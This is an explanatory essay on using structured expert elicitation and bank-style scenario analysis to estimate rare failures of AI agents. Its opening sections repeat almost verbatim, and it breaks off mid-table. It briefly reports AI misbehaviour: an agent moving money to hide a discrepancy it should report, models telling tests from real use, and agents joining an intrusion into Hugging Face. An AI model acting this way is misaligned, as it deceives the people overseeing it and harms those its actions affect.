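# Structured expert elicitation for rare failures of AI agents

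## Why rare losses have to be estimated by judgement

Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts, along with the uncertainty in those judgements. Analysts use it when they need a number for a decision but have too few observations to calculate one. Its uses range from nuclear safety to terrorism studies, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Banks have long used a version of it to estimate large losses they have never had, and since 2025 researchers have applied related methods to harm from AI systems.

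An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as code, browsers or payment systems. Its rare, serious failures can be misalignment, where the agent itself acts against the intentions of those who deployed it, or misuse, where a person uses the agent to cause harm. An agent that moves money between accounts to hide a discrepancy it was told to report is an example of misalignment, and a person using an agent to break into a company's network is an example of misuse. The frequency of misuse depends partly on how many people want to do the harm and how well their targets defend themselves. Criminologists and security staff know something about both, but misalignment has no population of offenders to count.

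Banks would classify many AI agent failures as operational risk. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international rulebook for bank capital, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. The Committee's list of loss types has entries for hacking damage and for "model / system misoperation", so a bank whose agent paid the wrong account would presumably record an ordinary operational loss.

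To estimate such a risk, an analyst needs its frequency and severity. Frequency is the expected number of events per year, often stated as "one in N years". Severity is the size of the loss if the event occurs. Since this size is unknown in advance, analysts describe it with a probability distribution, which they often summarise by its quantiles. For example, the 95% quantile is the value that the loss has a 95% chance of falling below.

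### What an event-free record can show

Suppose that serious failures arrive independently of one another at a constant rate of λ per year. The number of failures in n years then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none at all is e^(−λn). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

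e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

Statisticians know this as the rule of three.

| Exposure without an event | 95% upper bound on the frequency |
| --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3 per year |
| 10 years | about one in 3 years |
| 100 years | about one in 33 years |
| 300 years | one in 100 years |
| 3,000 years | one in 1,000 years |

Bounding a failure rate at one in 100 years therefore takes about 300 system-years without a failure, where a system-year is one system running for one year. Three hundred systems running for one year provide the same evidence as one system running for 300 years, provided that they fail independently and at the same rate. If one failure occurs, the same bound requires about 474 system-years.

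A clean record also gives very little information about where the true rate lies below the bound. Ten clean years have a 90% chance of occurring if the true frequency is one in 100 years, and a 99% chance if it is one in 1,000 years. Ten years without incident are therefore almost no reason to favour the lower frequency, although it represents a tenth of the risk. Dividing events by years gives a frequency of zero, which is plainly wrong for any system that can fail. A record with no events also contains no information about how severe a failure would be.

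All of this assumes a constant rate. Häger and Vormeland (2014), in *A discussion of Basel II and operational risk*, doubt that the rate is constant even in banking, where new products and controls keep changing the conditions under which losses arise. They contrast reading a probability as a true but unknown frequency, which more data would reveal, with reading it as an assessor's uncertainty, given what the assessor knows. For operational risk they prefer an approach built on the second reading, and they criticise the banking guidelines for demanding accurate inputs even where, as with judgements about a new product, there is nothing to check them against. Their position seems logically right to me for unprecedented events, but the approach has a drawback.

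## Why rare losses have to be estimated by judgement

Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting numerical estimates from experts, along with how uncertain those estimates are. Analysts use it when they need a number to make a decision but have too few observations to calculate one. Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that its uses range from nuclear safety to terrorism studies. Banks have long used a version of it to estimate large losses they have never had, and since 2025 researchers have applied related methods to harm from AI systems.

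An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as code, browsers or payment systems. In a misalignment scenario, the agent acts against the intentions of the people who deployed it, for example by moving money between accounts to hide a discrepancy it should have reported. In a misuse scenario, a person uses the agent to cause harm, for example to break into a company's network. How often misuse happens depends partly on how many people want to do the harm and how well their targets defend themselves. Security specialists know something about both, but misalignment has no population of offenders to count.

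Banks would classify many AI agent failures as operational risk. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international rulebook for bank capital, defines this as the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. The Committee's list of loss types already includes hacking damage and "model / system misoperation", so a bank whose agent paid the wrong account would presumably record an ordinary operational loss.

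To estimate such a risk, analysts need its frequency and its severity. Frequency is the expected number of events per year, often expressed as "one in N years". Severity is the size of the loss if the event occurs. Nobody knows that size in advance, so analysts describe it with a probability distribution, which they often summarise by its quantiles. For example, the loss has a 95% chance of falling below the 95% quantile.

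### What an event-free record can show

Suppose that serious failures arrive independently of one another at a constant rate of λ per year. The number of failures in n years then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none at all is e^(−λn). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

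e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

Statisticians know this as the rule of three.

| Exposure without an event | 95% upper bound on the frequency |
| --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3 per year |
| 10 years | about one in 3 years |
| 100 years | about one in 33 years |
| 300 years | one in 100 years |
| 3,000 years | one in 1,000 years |

Bounding a failure rate at one in 100 years takes about 300 system-years without a failure. A system-year is one system running for one year, so 300 systems running for one year give the same evidence as one system running for 300, provided that they fail independently and at the same rate. If one failure occurs, the same bound takes about 474 system-years.

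A clean record puts an upper bound on the failure rate but gives little indication of where the true rate lies below it. If the true frequency is one failure in 100 years, the chance of ten clean years is 90%. If it is one in 1,000 years, the chance is 99%. Ten years without a failure are therefore almost no reason to prefer the second figure to the first, although the second risk is a tenth of the size. Dividing events by years gives a frequency of zero, which is wrong for any system that can fail. A record with no failures also contains no information about how severe a failure would be.

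All of this assumes that the rate stays constant. Häger and Vormeland (2014), in *A discussion of Basel II and operational risk*, doubt that it does even in banking, where new products and controls keep changing the conditions under which losses arise. They contrast treating risk as a true but unknown frequency, which more data would reveal, with treating it as a description of an assessor's uncertainty, given what the assessor knows. They think the second approach suits operational risk better, and they criticise the banking guidelines for demanding accuracy from inputs, such as judgements about a new product, when there is nothing to measure that accuracy against. That criticism seems right for unprecedented events, but if outcomes are unlikely to show that an expert's estimate was wrong, there has to be some other way to tell an informed estimate from a guess.

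### Why AI agents make the problem harder

Developers replace the model behind an agent within months, and the new version may behave differently. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), agents in early 2025 could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person under ten minutes. A year later the figure was about half an hour, and it has grown a good deal since. A year without losses from the earlier version is evidence about a less capable system, which people probably trusted with smaller jobs.

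Banks have the same difficulty in a milder form. The Basel Committee considers a bank's past losses most relevant when they have a clear link to its current activities, technology and risk controls. An analyst could allow for this by discounting old exposure. If a year of the old version's record counts as a fraction w of a year of the new version's, the bound becomes 3/(wn), and with w at one quarter, 300 clean system-years bound the frequency at only one in 25 years. But the record does not contain w, so even this calculation requires somebody to judge how closely the new version resembles the old one.

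Agents run in thousands of copies, so exposure builds up far faster than it does for banks. This tightens the bound on how often each copy fails, but not the bound on how often a failure occurs somewhere in the fleet. If 10,000 copies run for six months without a serious failure, that gives 5,000 system-years and bounds the frequency for each copy at about one failure in 1,700 years. Across all 10,000 copies, the same bound allows six serious failures a year. In general, for N copies running T years without a failure, the bound is 3/(NT) per copy and 3/T for the fleet, so the number of copies cancels out. A company that runs one agent can take some comfort from the per-copy bound, but a regulator or an insurer who cares about any failure anywhere has only six months of evidence. The bounds also depend on copies failing independently, and because the copies share one underlying model, a single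 unusual input or newly discovered attack could affect many of them at once.

We can also be less sure that a clean record is accurate for AI agents than for, say, power stations. People may not notice a failure, may not report it, or may not be able to tell whether the AI system or its user was responsible. Testing before release could in principle be an easy way to add exposure, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so an hour of testing can't simply be counted as an hour of deployment. For misuse, analysts often want to know the uplift, meaning the increase in a risk that comes from access to AI, and measuring it requires a baseline of attacks carried out without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect such attacks to become harder to observe as AI becomes part of ordinary criminal practice.

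Engineers can estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened by breaking it down into smaller failures, assigning a probability to each and combining the probabilities through a logical diagram. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Jackson and colleagues take as a model, did this for nuclear accidents. The method works best where people can list the ways a system might fail before it does, which is hard for agents working in open-ended environments. Breaking the failure into parts still helps, but for many of the parts the only available probability is an expert's estimate.

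### Why banks faced the problem first

Basel II, the version of the international capital rules that came into use in 2007, required banks to hold capital against operational losses. Its two simpler methods based the amount on a bank's income. Häger and Vormeland point out that bad risk management can reduce a bank's income, which then lowers its capital requirement. Under the third method, a bank could use its own model if its supervisor approved. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* set the capital requirement equal to the risk measure produced by the bank's internal system.

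The standard for that measure was a one-year loss estimate at 99.9% confidence, meaning a loss that the bank would expect to exceed in only one year out of 1,000. By the rule of three, a bank would need about 3,000 years without such a loss to show from experience alone that it is that rare. So the rules required four kinds of input: the bank's own losses, data on losses elsewhere, scenario analysis, and factors describing the bank's business environment and internal controls. In scenario analysis, experts estimate the frequency and severity of a described loss event, usually in a workshop.

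In practice, the experts supplied much of the information about very large losses. The Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2010), draft guidelines for banks using their own models, summarises an international data collection. Many banks had about 20 times as many scenarios of losses above €10 million as actual losses of that size. Each scenario has its own, usually low, frequency, so this ratio does not mean that the experts overstated the risk twentyfold. Taken together, the scenarios implied a frequency of large losses that was broadly consistent with the banks' own loss records. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few large losses on record, the comparison could only have exposed gross errors. It also has little bearing on the one-in-1,000-year loss that the models were meant to estimate.

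There was much less agreement on how to combine the four inputs. The Basel Committee found that practice varied especially widely here, both within and between countries, so two banks with similar risks could arrive at different amounts of capital. In March 2016 it proposed a single formula to replace all the existing methods. The stated aim was to balance simplicity, comparability and sensitivity to risk, according to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association of financial firms that pool data on operational losses. The Committee settled the rules in December 2017. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2020) gives 31 December 2022 as the day the old chapter lapsed. The replacement took effect in the Basel framework the next day, though countries have adopted it on their own timetables.

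The new formula multiplies two numbers, neither of which depends on expert scenarios. The first is a charge on a measure of the bank's income and business volume, at rates that rise from 12% to 18% as the bank gets larger. In the Basel Committee's own example, a bank with a measure of €35 billion has a charge of €5.37 billion. The second number adjusts that charge according to how it compares with 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over the previous ten years. Average losses of about €358 million a year would leave this bank's requirement unchanged, and heavier losses would raise it. National supervisors may switch the adjustment off, as the United Kingdom has chosen to do, according to ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules*.

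Scenarios are still used outside the formula, which belongs to Pillar 1, the minimum requirement. Under Pillar 2, supervisors check whether a bank has enough capital for all its risks, and the Basel Committee's *Supervisory review process* gives particular attention to risks that Pillar 1 does not fully capture. The Basel II text on this subject, *The Second Pillar*, already instructed banks to review whether the scenarios in their capital assessments were reasonable and valid. Scenario analysis is also a standard part of stress testing. The Committee's *Stress testing* (2026) lists operational risks among those that banks may need to cover, and it allows scenarios without a historical basis where past data contain no severe crisis.

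A stress test is easier in one respect, because a bank can estimate what a severe but plausible event would cost without estimating how often it occurs. The abandoned models needed both numbers. Bank regulators stopped letting the experts' estimates set minimum capital, but this does not prove that the frequencies were wrong, since nobody could have checked a one-in-1,000-year estimate in the time available. The regulators could use income and a decade of losses instead, but no comparable proxy exists yet for the risk from an AI agent.

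### Who now asks for such estimates of AI

The most explicit request comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that gives developers of the most capable models one way to meet their obligations under the European Union's AI Act. Those obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission enforces them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

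Developers who sign the Code commit to writing scenarios for each systemic risk, modelling how the harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity. They must cover four risks. One is loss of control, which under the Code may arise from misalignment with human intent. The others are harmful manipulation, large-scale cyber-attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and these mostly involve misuse. The Code addresses models, whereas an agent is a model together with its tools and surrounding software, but under the Code developers should also consider foreseeable integrations of that kind.

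The Code requires methods that are at least "state of the art" for both modelling and estimation, but it does not name any. The glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines the phrase only as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The Code lists expert interviews and panels among several possible sources of information, and developers may use surveys and aggregate forecasts to estimate how soon a model will reach a higher tier of risk. They may express their estimates as probability distributions or as labels such as "moderate" or "critical".

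Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks for severe harms. They find that neither law comes with an agreed method for producing the estimates. Both quantitative approaches that they compare in detail take some of their numbers from experts. They warn that this work is slow, costly and open to mental biases, and that it usually needs an experienced facilitator. They also observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements without test results or real incidents to start from, even though expert judgement is supposed to supplement such evidence.

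## How a bank scenario workshop produces a loss distribution

The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) reports the fullest survey of banks' scenario workshops, which dates from 2008, when workshop results still counted towards minimum capital. Of the 42 banks covered, 38 held workshops with staff from several units, 29 interviewed experts individually and eight sent out questionnaires; many used more than one method. In the 31 banks that fed scenarios directly into the capital calculation, scenarios contributed a median of 55% of the total.

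A bank scenario workshop produces a distribution of annual losses, but the experts usually supply only two or three of the numbers behind it. Suppose a bank worries that a faulty update to its payment software could send a large batch of payments twice, and that some recipients might refuse to return the money.

### Preparing the workshop

Banks often choose scenarios from a list of loss types. The Basel list has seven broad categories and 20 narrower ones, and the duplicate payments would belong under errors in processing transactions. In *Operational Risk Working Party*, a guide from the UK actuarial profession to checking such models, Kelliher, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) doubt that scenarios for the seven broad categories alone would cover a firm's risks. They also suggest recording the scenarios that the experts considered and rejected, so that a reviewer can see whether the selection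 leaned towards common small losses or rare large ones. Firms often just update the previous year's scenarios, which can leave out risks that have appeared since.

The description must then define which events count. Including duplicate batches that the bank recovers the next morning raises the frequency and lowers the typical loss, so everyone in the workshop needs to use the same definition. Kelliher and colleagues recommend recording which controls the experts assume will fail, because experts can trust controls too much. They also recommend estimating the loss without deducting any insurance payout, since the insurer may dispute the claim.

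Before the workshop, the bank sends the experts a pack of evidence. The actuaries would include past losses at the bank and elsewhere, near misses, assessments of controls, the size of the exposed business and any plans that could change it. For this scenario, the pack might contain a history of payment errors (including duplicate batches that staff caught in time), the value of a typical batch and the date of the next system upgrade. *Scenario quantification for operational risk modeling*, a problem sheet from Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, for a workshop of applied researchers, notes that past losses also tend to anchor the experts' estimates.

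The participants are business managers and specialists in the risk. Kelliher and colleagues suggest checking their seniority, length of service and qualifications, and whether they represent enough of the firm. In the *Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (2011), four US regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS) asked banks to train participants in the process and noted that the results also depend on the facilitator's skill. None of these criteria measures how accurate a person's earlier estimates were.

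### Asking for frequency and severity

According to OSFI, the usual answer gives a frequency, such as one in 5 years, and a range for the loss, such as $100,000 to $500,000. Banks ask for these estimates in several ways. The Accord Implementation Group's *Internal Data Template* (2008), which contains the forms for the Basel Committee's 2008 survey, has separate pages for severity quantiles, loss bands and individual scenarios with a single loss amount. Other banks fix the frequencies in advance and ask for the loss that goes with each, as *Structured Scenarios* (Yao, Condamin and Naim, 2018) describes.

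Suppose that an expert at the hypothetical bank believes that a duplicate batch will cause a loss once in 20 years, that half of these losses will exceed $20m and that one in 20 will exceed $200m. If severity follows a lognormal distribution, the same opinion looks like this in the three main formats:

| Format | The expert's answer | What the expert has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst loss in N years | $65m for 100 years, about $350m for 1,000 years | Combine frequency and severity mentally |
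| Severity quantiles | One event in 20 years, with a median of $20m and a 95% quantile of $200m | Imagine that the event has happened, then judge how bad it could be |
| Loss bands | Below $10m once in 65 years, $10m to $100m once in 35 years, above $100m once in 160 years | Estimate a separate frequency for each band |

"Worst loss in N years" has two meanings, although it sounds the most natural. The $65m in the table is the loss the bank would exceed once in 100 years on average, but there is a 63% chance that at least one loss in a given century will be larger. Someone who takes the question to mean the median worst loss in a century should answer about $90m. The format also gives no useful answer for short periods, because if the event happens once in 20 years, the most likely worst loss over ten years is zero.

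Experts often mix up the two judgements even though the quantile format separates them. Kelliher and colleagues give the example of an event that happens once in 5 years, for which the analyst wants the loss that only one event in 20 would exceed. The bank would see a loss that large once in 100 years, but experts too often give the loss they expect to see once in 20 years. With the severities assumed above, they would answer about $50m instead of $200m, and the 99.9% annual loss would come out at about $90m instead of about $740m. A facilitator can catch this mistake by reading the answer back as a frequency: "So you expect a loss above $50m only once in 100 years?"

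With loss bands, experts don't have to estimate quantiles, and they can compare each band with the bank's records. But the top band usually has no upper limit, so somebody still has to choose the shape of the tail. In the *Internal Data Template*'s rogue-trading example, the bank expects between 0.4 and 0.6 losses a year above $100,000, and the example doesn't indicate whether such a loss would be closer to $200,000 or $200m. A single scenario, such as a $20m loss once in 20 years, gives even less information because it leaves out the spread.

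Kelliher and colleagues suggest offering experts a short list of frequencies, such as once every 2, 5, 10, 20 or 40 years, to make their answers more consistent. This could work for ordinary bank losses, but such a list has no option for an expert who thinks an event happens once in 500 years. OSFI treated the best way to question experts as an open problem, and asked the researchers which questions work in a group and which probability distributions suit the answers.

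### Independent challenge

People outside the workshop should question the estimates before anyone fits a distribution to them. The Basel Committee's 2010 draft guidelines list this independent challenge among nine features of a sound scenario process, along with experienced facilitators, a repeatable procedure and written reasons for each estimate. According to the Committee's earlier survey, however, the risk staff who reviewed the scenarios often ran the workshops too. Supervisors also found that the documentation was sometimes incomplete. Only 17 of the 42 banks took explicit steps against overconfidence, and only 11 against anchoring.

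Kelliher and colleagues describe another common weakness: experts name a loss figure in the workshop, and nobody investigates it afterwards. At the hypothetical bank, a reviewer could check the value of the largest payment batch and how much money the bank failed to recover after earlier errors. If the largest batch is worth $150m, a $200m loss needs further explanation, such as compensation to customers or a fault that runs for several days.

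The actuaries also warn against making the extreme loss a larger version of the typical one. In their cyber-attack example, the typical loss might come from a data breach and the extreme loss from a breach combined with ransomware. For the payment scenario, the typical case might be one batch that staff notice the same day, while the extreme case might occur only if both the payment check and the daily account reconciliation fail.

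### Fitting the distributions and simulating a year

The standard model has two parts. The number of events in a year, N, follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λ, and each event causes a loss X drawn from a severity distribution. The annual loss S is the sum of the individual losses:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N, with S = 0 when there are no events.

In the Basel Committee's survey, 39 of the 42 banks used a Poisson distribution for frequency. Banks agreed much less on severity, but the lognormal was the most common choice among those that used one distribution for the whole range of losses. A loss is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. This rules out negative losses and allows a few very large ones. Modelers usually assume that losses are independent and come from the same distribution, so in the model one failure doesn't make another more likely or more expensive.

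The bank's experts have supplied enough to fix all the parameters. A frequency of one in 20 years gives λ = 0.05. A lognormal distribution has two parameters, μ and σ, and its median is e^μ, so μ = ln 20 with losses in millions of dollars. The 95% quantile is e^(μ + 1.645σ), where 1.645 is the 95% quantile of the standard normal distribution. Dividing the 95% quantile by the median removes μ:

200/20 = e^(1.645σ), so σ = ln(10)/1.645 ≈ 1.40.

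Analysts usually simulate the annual loss. For each simulated year, the computer draws a number of events from the Poisson distribution, draws a loss for each event and adds up the losses. About 95% of the years have no events and therefore no loss. The analyst then sorts the yearly totals and reads off the 99.9% quantile, the level set by the old capital rules.

The result can be unstable because it depends on so few simulated years. In a run of 10,000 years, only about ten lie beyond the 99.9% quantile, and the estimate has a standard error of nearly 20%. With a million years, the standard error falls to about 2%. Kelliher and colleagues say that a stable tail estimate can take more than a million simulations, and they recommend checking that further runs no longer change the answer. More runs reduce simulation error but don't make the experts' numbers any more accurate.

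The single-loss approximation gives nearly the same answer without a computer. For rare events with a long-tailed severity, a terrible year almost always contains one terrible loss. The chance that the annual loss exceeds x is therefore roughly the frequency of events multiplied by the chance that one event costs more than x:

P(S > x) ≈ λ × P(X > x).

For the 99.9% annual loss, the left side is 0.001. Dividing by λ = 0.05 gives 0.02, so the analyst needs the loss that only one event in 50 exceeds. This is the 98% quantile of severity:

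x = 20 × e^(1.40 × 2.054) ≈ $350m.

The approximation leaves out the combined cost of two or more moderate losses in the same year. At this frequency, two events occur in the same year only about once in 800 years, and including them changes the result by about 1%.

### Which judgement matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much the answer depends on each judgement. The figures come from the single-loss approximation and are rounded to the nearest $10m.

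| Change | σ | 99.9% annual loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.40 | $350m |
| Frequency doubles to one in 10 years | 1.40 | $520m |
| 95% severity quantile doubles to $400m | 1.82 | $840m |
| Median loss doubles to $40m | 0.98 | $300m |
| Analyst treats $200m as the 90% quantile | 1.80 | $800m |
| Analyst treats $200m as the 99% quantile | 0.99 | $150m |

Doubling the frequency raises the answer by about half, while doubling the 95% severity quantile more than doubles it. A roughly tenfold rise in frequency has the same effect as a two-and-a-half-fold rise in the severity quantile.

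The severity quantile is also the hardest judgement to test. If the experts are right, the bank will have a duplicate-payment loss once in 20 years but a loss above $200m only once in 400 years. A group of 40 similar banks could expect two duplicate-payment losses a year between them, which would soon give a rough check on the frequency, but a loss above $200m only once a decade. In real data too, a few very large losses account for much of the total. BIS's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* covers 10.6 million operational losses reported by banks, of which the 20 largest made up 29.5% of the total value.

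If the experts raise the typical (median) loss from $20m to $40m but leave the severe loss (the 95% quantile) at $200m, the 99.9% annual loss falls by about a sixth, because the fitted distribution is narrower and has a shorter tail beyond $200m. The Basel Committee's draft guidelines require the capital figure to rise when the underlying risk does, and an expert who doubled the typical loss would surely expect that too. A facilitator should therefore ask whether the severe loss needs to change as well.

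The last two rows of the table show what happens when the experts describe a loss as "severe" and leave the analyst to decide which quantile they meant. Kelliher and colleagues found results to be very sensitive to this choice. Here the same $200m produces results from $150m to $800m. "Typical" is also ambiguous, since analysts may take it to mean either the median or the mean. If the experts meant that the mean was $20m, no lognormal distribution would fit their answers, because its 95% quantile is never more than about 3.9 times its mean.

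The analyst usually chooses the distribution, which is a further judgement. In many of the models that supervisors saw, banks chose the curve in advance and used the experts' answers only to set its parameters. The Basel Committee objected to using one curve, usually the lognormal, for every kind of risk, because this assumes that fraud and fires have tails of the same basic shape. Two answers cannot show whether the shape is wrong, because any curve with two adjustable parameters can usually pass through both points. A third answer would test the shape. The lognormal in the example has a 75% quantile of about $50m, so an expert who put that quantile at $100m would be describing a different distribution.

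Kelliher and colleagues recommend trying an alternative to the lognormal, such as the Weibull distribution. A Weibull fitted to the same median and 95% quantile gives a 99.9% annual loss of about $300m, compared with $350m for the lognormal. The results are fairly close because the calculation uses the 98% quantile of severity, which is only slightly beyond the experts' 95% quantile. For an event that happened every year, the calculation would use the 99.9% quantile of severity, which is about $740m under the Weibull and $1.5bn under the lognormal. The actuaries advise against curves with four or more parameters because they would add detail that the experts' answers can't support.

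### Sign-off and use

Senior managers normally approve the finished scenario. Kelliher and colleagues recommend that each area's manager sign off its scenarios, because managers who are responsible for the numbers take the exercise more seriously. They also advise reviewers to look closely at any changes made at this stage, since a manager may reduce an embarrassing figure. A seemingly modest cut in the 95% quantile, from $200m to $150m, lowers the 99.9% annual loss from about $350m to about $250m.

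The bank then has to combine the scenario with its other evidence. In the 2008 survey, 12 of the 42 banks put individual scenario losses into the same calculation as real losses. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS considered it difficult to do this credibly, because it mixes imagined losses with recorded ones. They suggested running a separate scenario model as a benchmark. The bank would estimate its risk from loss data, put a confidence interval around the result and check whether the scenario model's estimate fell inside it. This prevents workshop results from changing the main estimate unnoticed, but the bank needs enough loss data to produce that estimate.

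The Basel Committee also wanted banks to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the capital figure and report it as a range. For the duplicate payments, a range covering the changes in the table would run from about $150m to over $800m. This is much less convenient than a single figure, but it represents the workshop's findings more fairly.

### Modelling what drives the loss

Yao and colleagues argue that the final number in an ordinary workshop is only loosely connected to the assumptions. The experts may discuss payment volumes and controls for an hour and then name $200m without calculating it from either. Two of the three authors, Condamin and Naim, developed an alternative called the exposure, occurrence and impact (XOI) method, so they have a stake in the comparison. Their criticism still fits the example, because a reader can't tell from the three numbers how the experts arrived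 at them.

The method replaces the single guess about a loss with a model of how exposure, occurrence and impact produce it. Exposure is the number of units that an event could strike, such as computer systems, employees or products. Occurrence is the chance that the event strikes a unit during the year. Impact is the resulting loss, which the analyst calculates from quantities such as the time needed to restore a system. The unit of exposure has to carry the risk. *Bayesian Networks for Risk Measurement*, a textbook chapter on the method, gives the example of a truck fleet, where the right measure is the distance driven because a truck adds no accident risk until somebody drives it.

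At the hypothetical bank, the unit could be a software update. If the bank makes 50 updates a year and each has a one in 1,000 chance of sending a batch twice, the frequency is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year, or once in 20 years. If a batch is worth $400m and the bank fails to recover 5% of it, the loss is $20m. For a $200m loss, the bank would have to fail to recover half the batch. The bank can look up the number of updates and the value of a batch, so the experts need to estimate only the failure rate and the share recovered. If the bank later doubles its number of updates, it can double the estimated frequency without holding another workshop, provided each update is as safe as before.

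Yao and colleagues work through a larger example, in which an outside attack disables one or more of a bank's critical applications. The main inputs are as follows:

| Quantity | Value in the example | Main source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical applications | 5 | Bank records |
| Chance of a successful attack | 5% to 20% a year for each application | Experts and loss data |
| Type of attack | 80% long and partial, 20% short and total | Experts and loss data |
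| Revenue that depends on the application | $10m to $20m for cards or loans | Bank records |
| Share of revenue lost | 20% in a long attack, 100% in a short one | Experts |
| Time to recovery | 2 to 12 days in a long attack, up to 2 days in a short one | Recovery specialists and outside research |

If the revenue figures are daily, as the calculation seems to require, a seven-day partial attack on the card system would cost about $15m × 20% × 7 = $21m in lost revenue. Customer compensation and repairs would add to this. A computer simulates a year a million times. Each time, it draws whether an attack succeeds against each exposed application and adds the loss if it does. The analyst can then change one quantity, for example by halving the recovery time, and see how much that would save.

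This makes the experts' reasoning easier to criticise, but large guesses remain. In the example, assuming that attacks are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is 23% if each application has a 5% chance, and 67% if each has a 20% chance. The records of revenue and transactions cannot narrow that range. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the method aims to find the loss distribution implied by the experts' assessments rather than the true one, and that it is difficult to validate. *A pilot project for peer benchmarking of operational risk scenarios* (Condamin, Marie and Naim, 2018) reports that eight US banks tried the method, but comparing banks cannot establish that any of them was right.

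Kelliher and colleagues think that calculating losses from the factors that drive them could strengthen expert judgement. Analysts often use Bayesian networks for this calculation, and the paper's main concern about these networks is that analysts add too many subjective inputs and end up with false precision. Kelliher and colleagues recommend starting with a simple model and adding a variable only if the improvement in the result justifies the added complexity.

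They also warn that the results depend heavily on how the parts of the model affect one another, which is especially hard to estimate. In the cyber-attack example, suppose each of the five applications has a one in eight chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, all five will fail in the same year about once in 33,000 years. But if the applications share a login system, one stolen administrator password could disable them all, and the worst case would happen about as often as such a theft.

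## Breaking an AI agent failure into quantities experts can estimate

The experts at the hypothetical bank could estimate duplicate payments because they all knew what a duplicate payment was. "An AI agent causes a catastrophe" is much less specific, so one expert may picture a stolen customer database and another a regional power cut. If their estimates differ by a factor of 100, nobody can tell whether they disagree about AI agents or have answered different questions.

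### Defining the event

A usable scenario specifies the event, the smallest loss that counts, the period and the population of deployments. For example:

| Part of the definition | Misuse scenario | Misalignment scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | A criminal gang breaks into a medium-sized company and demands a ransom | An agent does something harmful that its operator has not authorised, and nobody notices in time to prevent the loss |
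| Loss threshold | None; the estimate covers all losses | More than $10m |
| Period | One year | One year |
| Population | All gangs of about ten people that attack such companies | 10 million sessions with one developer's agents |

The event is harder to define for misalignment, because people may never agree on what an agent intended. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) avoids this problem by counting any action on a resource the operator has not approved, whatever the reason. Reviewers can usually check this in logs. But the rule would miss an agent that hides a discrepancy by moving money between two accounts it is allowed to use. The definition also needs a list of prohibited effects, such as falsifying a record, and should state whether honest mistakes count.

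Experts also need to know where one event ends and the next begins. Bouke describes a 2026 case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an improvised message board during testing, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A panel could count the intrusion as one event or as 700. If the question is about losses above $10m, it is better to count one event, since 700 losses of $20,000 from the same cause would total $14m.

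The population also needs a unit. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agent safety and found 17 units of exposure, from a single tool call to a minute of running time. A session may contain hundreds of tool calls, so an expert who applies a per-call failure rate to a question about sessions could be wrong by a factor of hundreds. Because developers replace models so often, a question about a one-year period should also specify whether it concerns today's version or whatever version people are using during the year.

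### SaferAI's model of misuse

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, has published a detailed model for misuse. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the loss from one kind of attack as the product of four factors:

expected annual loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

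Some banks have tried the exposure, occurrence and impact method, which works on the same principle. In this model, attempted attacks take the place of exposure. It separates actors from attempts because AI might add actors by attracting people who previously lacked the skill, and might also increase attempts by letting existing gangs work faster.

Analysts choose scenarios by combining a type of actor, a type of target and a method of attack. The example lists in Murray and colleagues give 560 combinations, far too many to model. The companion study of cyber-attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), keeps nine, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage.

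They first estimate what each factor would be without AI. In the ransomware scenario, they start from about 700 groups that carry out attacks with rented software. They assume that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size and that 40% of those gangs target medium-sized companies. They then narrow the count by the gangs' methods, which leaves about ten.

| Factor, without AI | Most likely value | 5% to 95% range |
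| --- | --- | --- |
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Follows from the separate steps |
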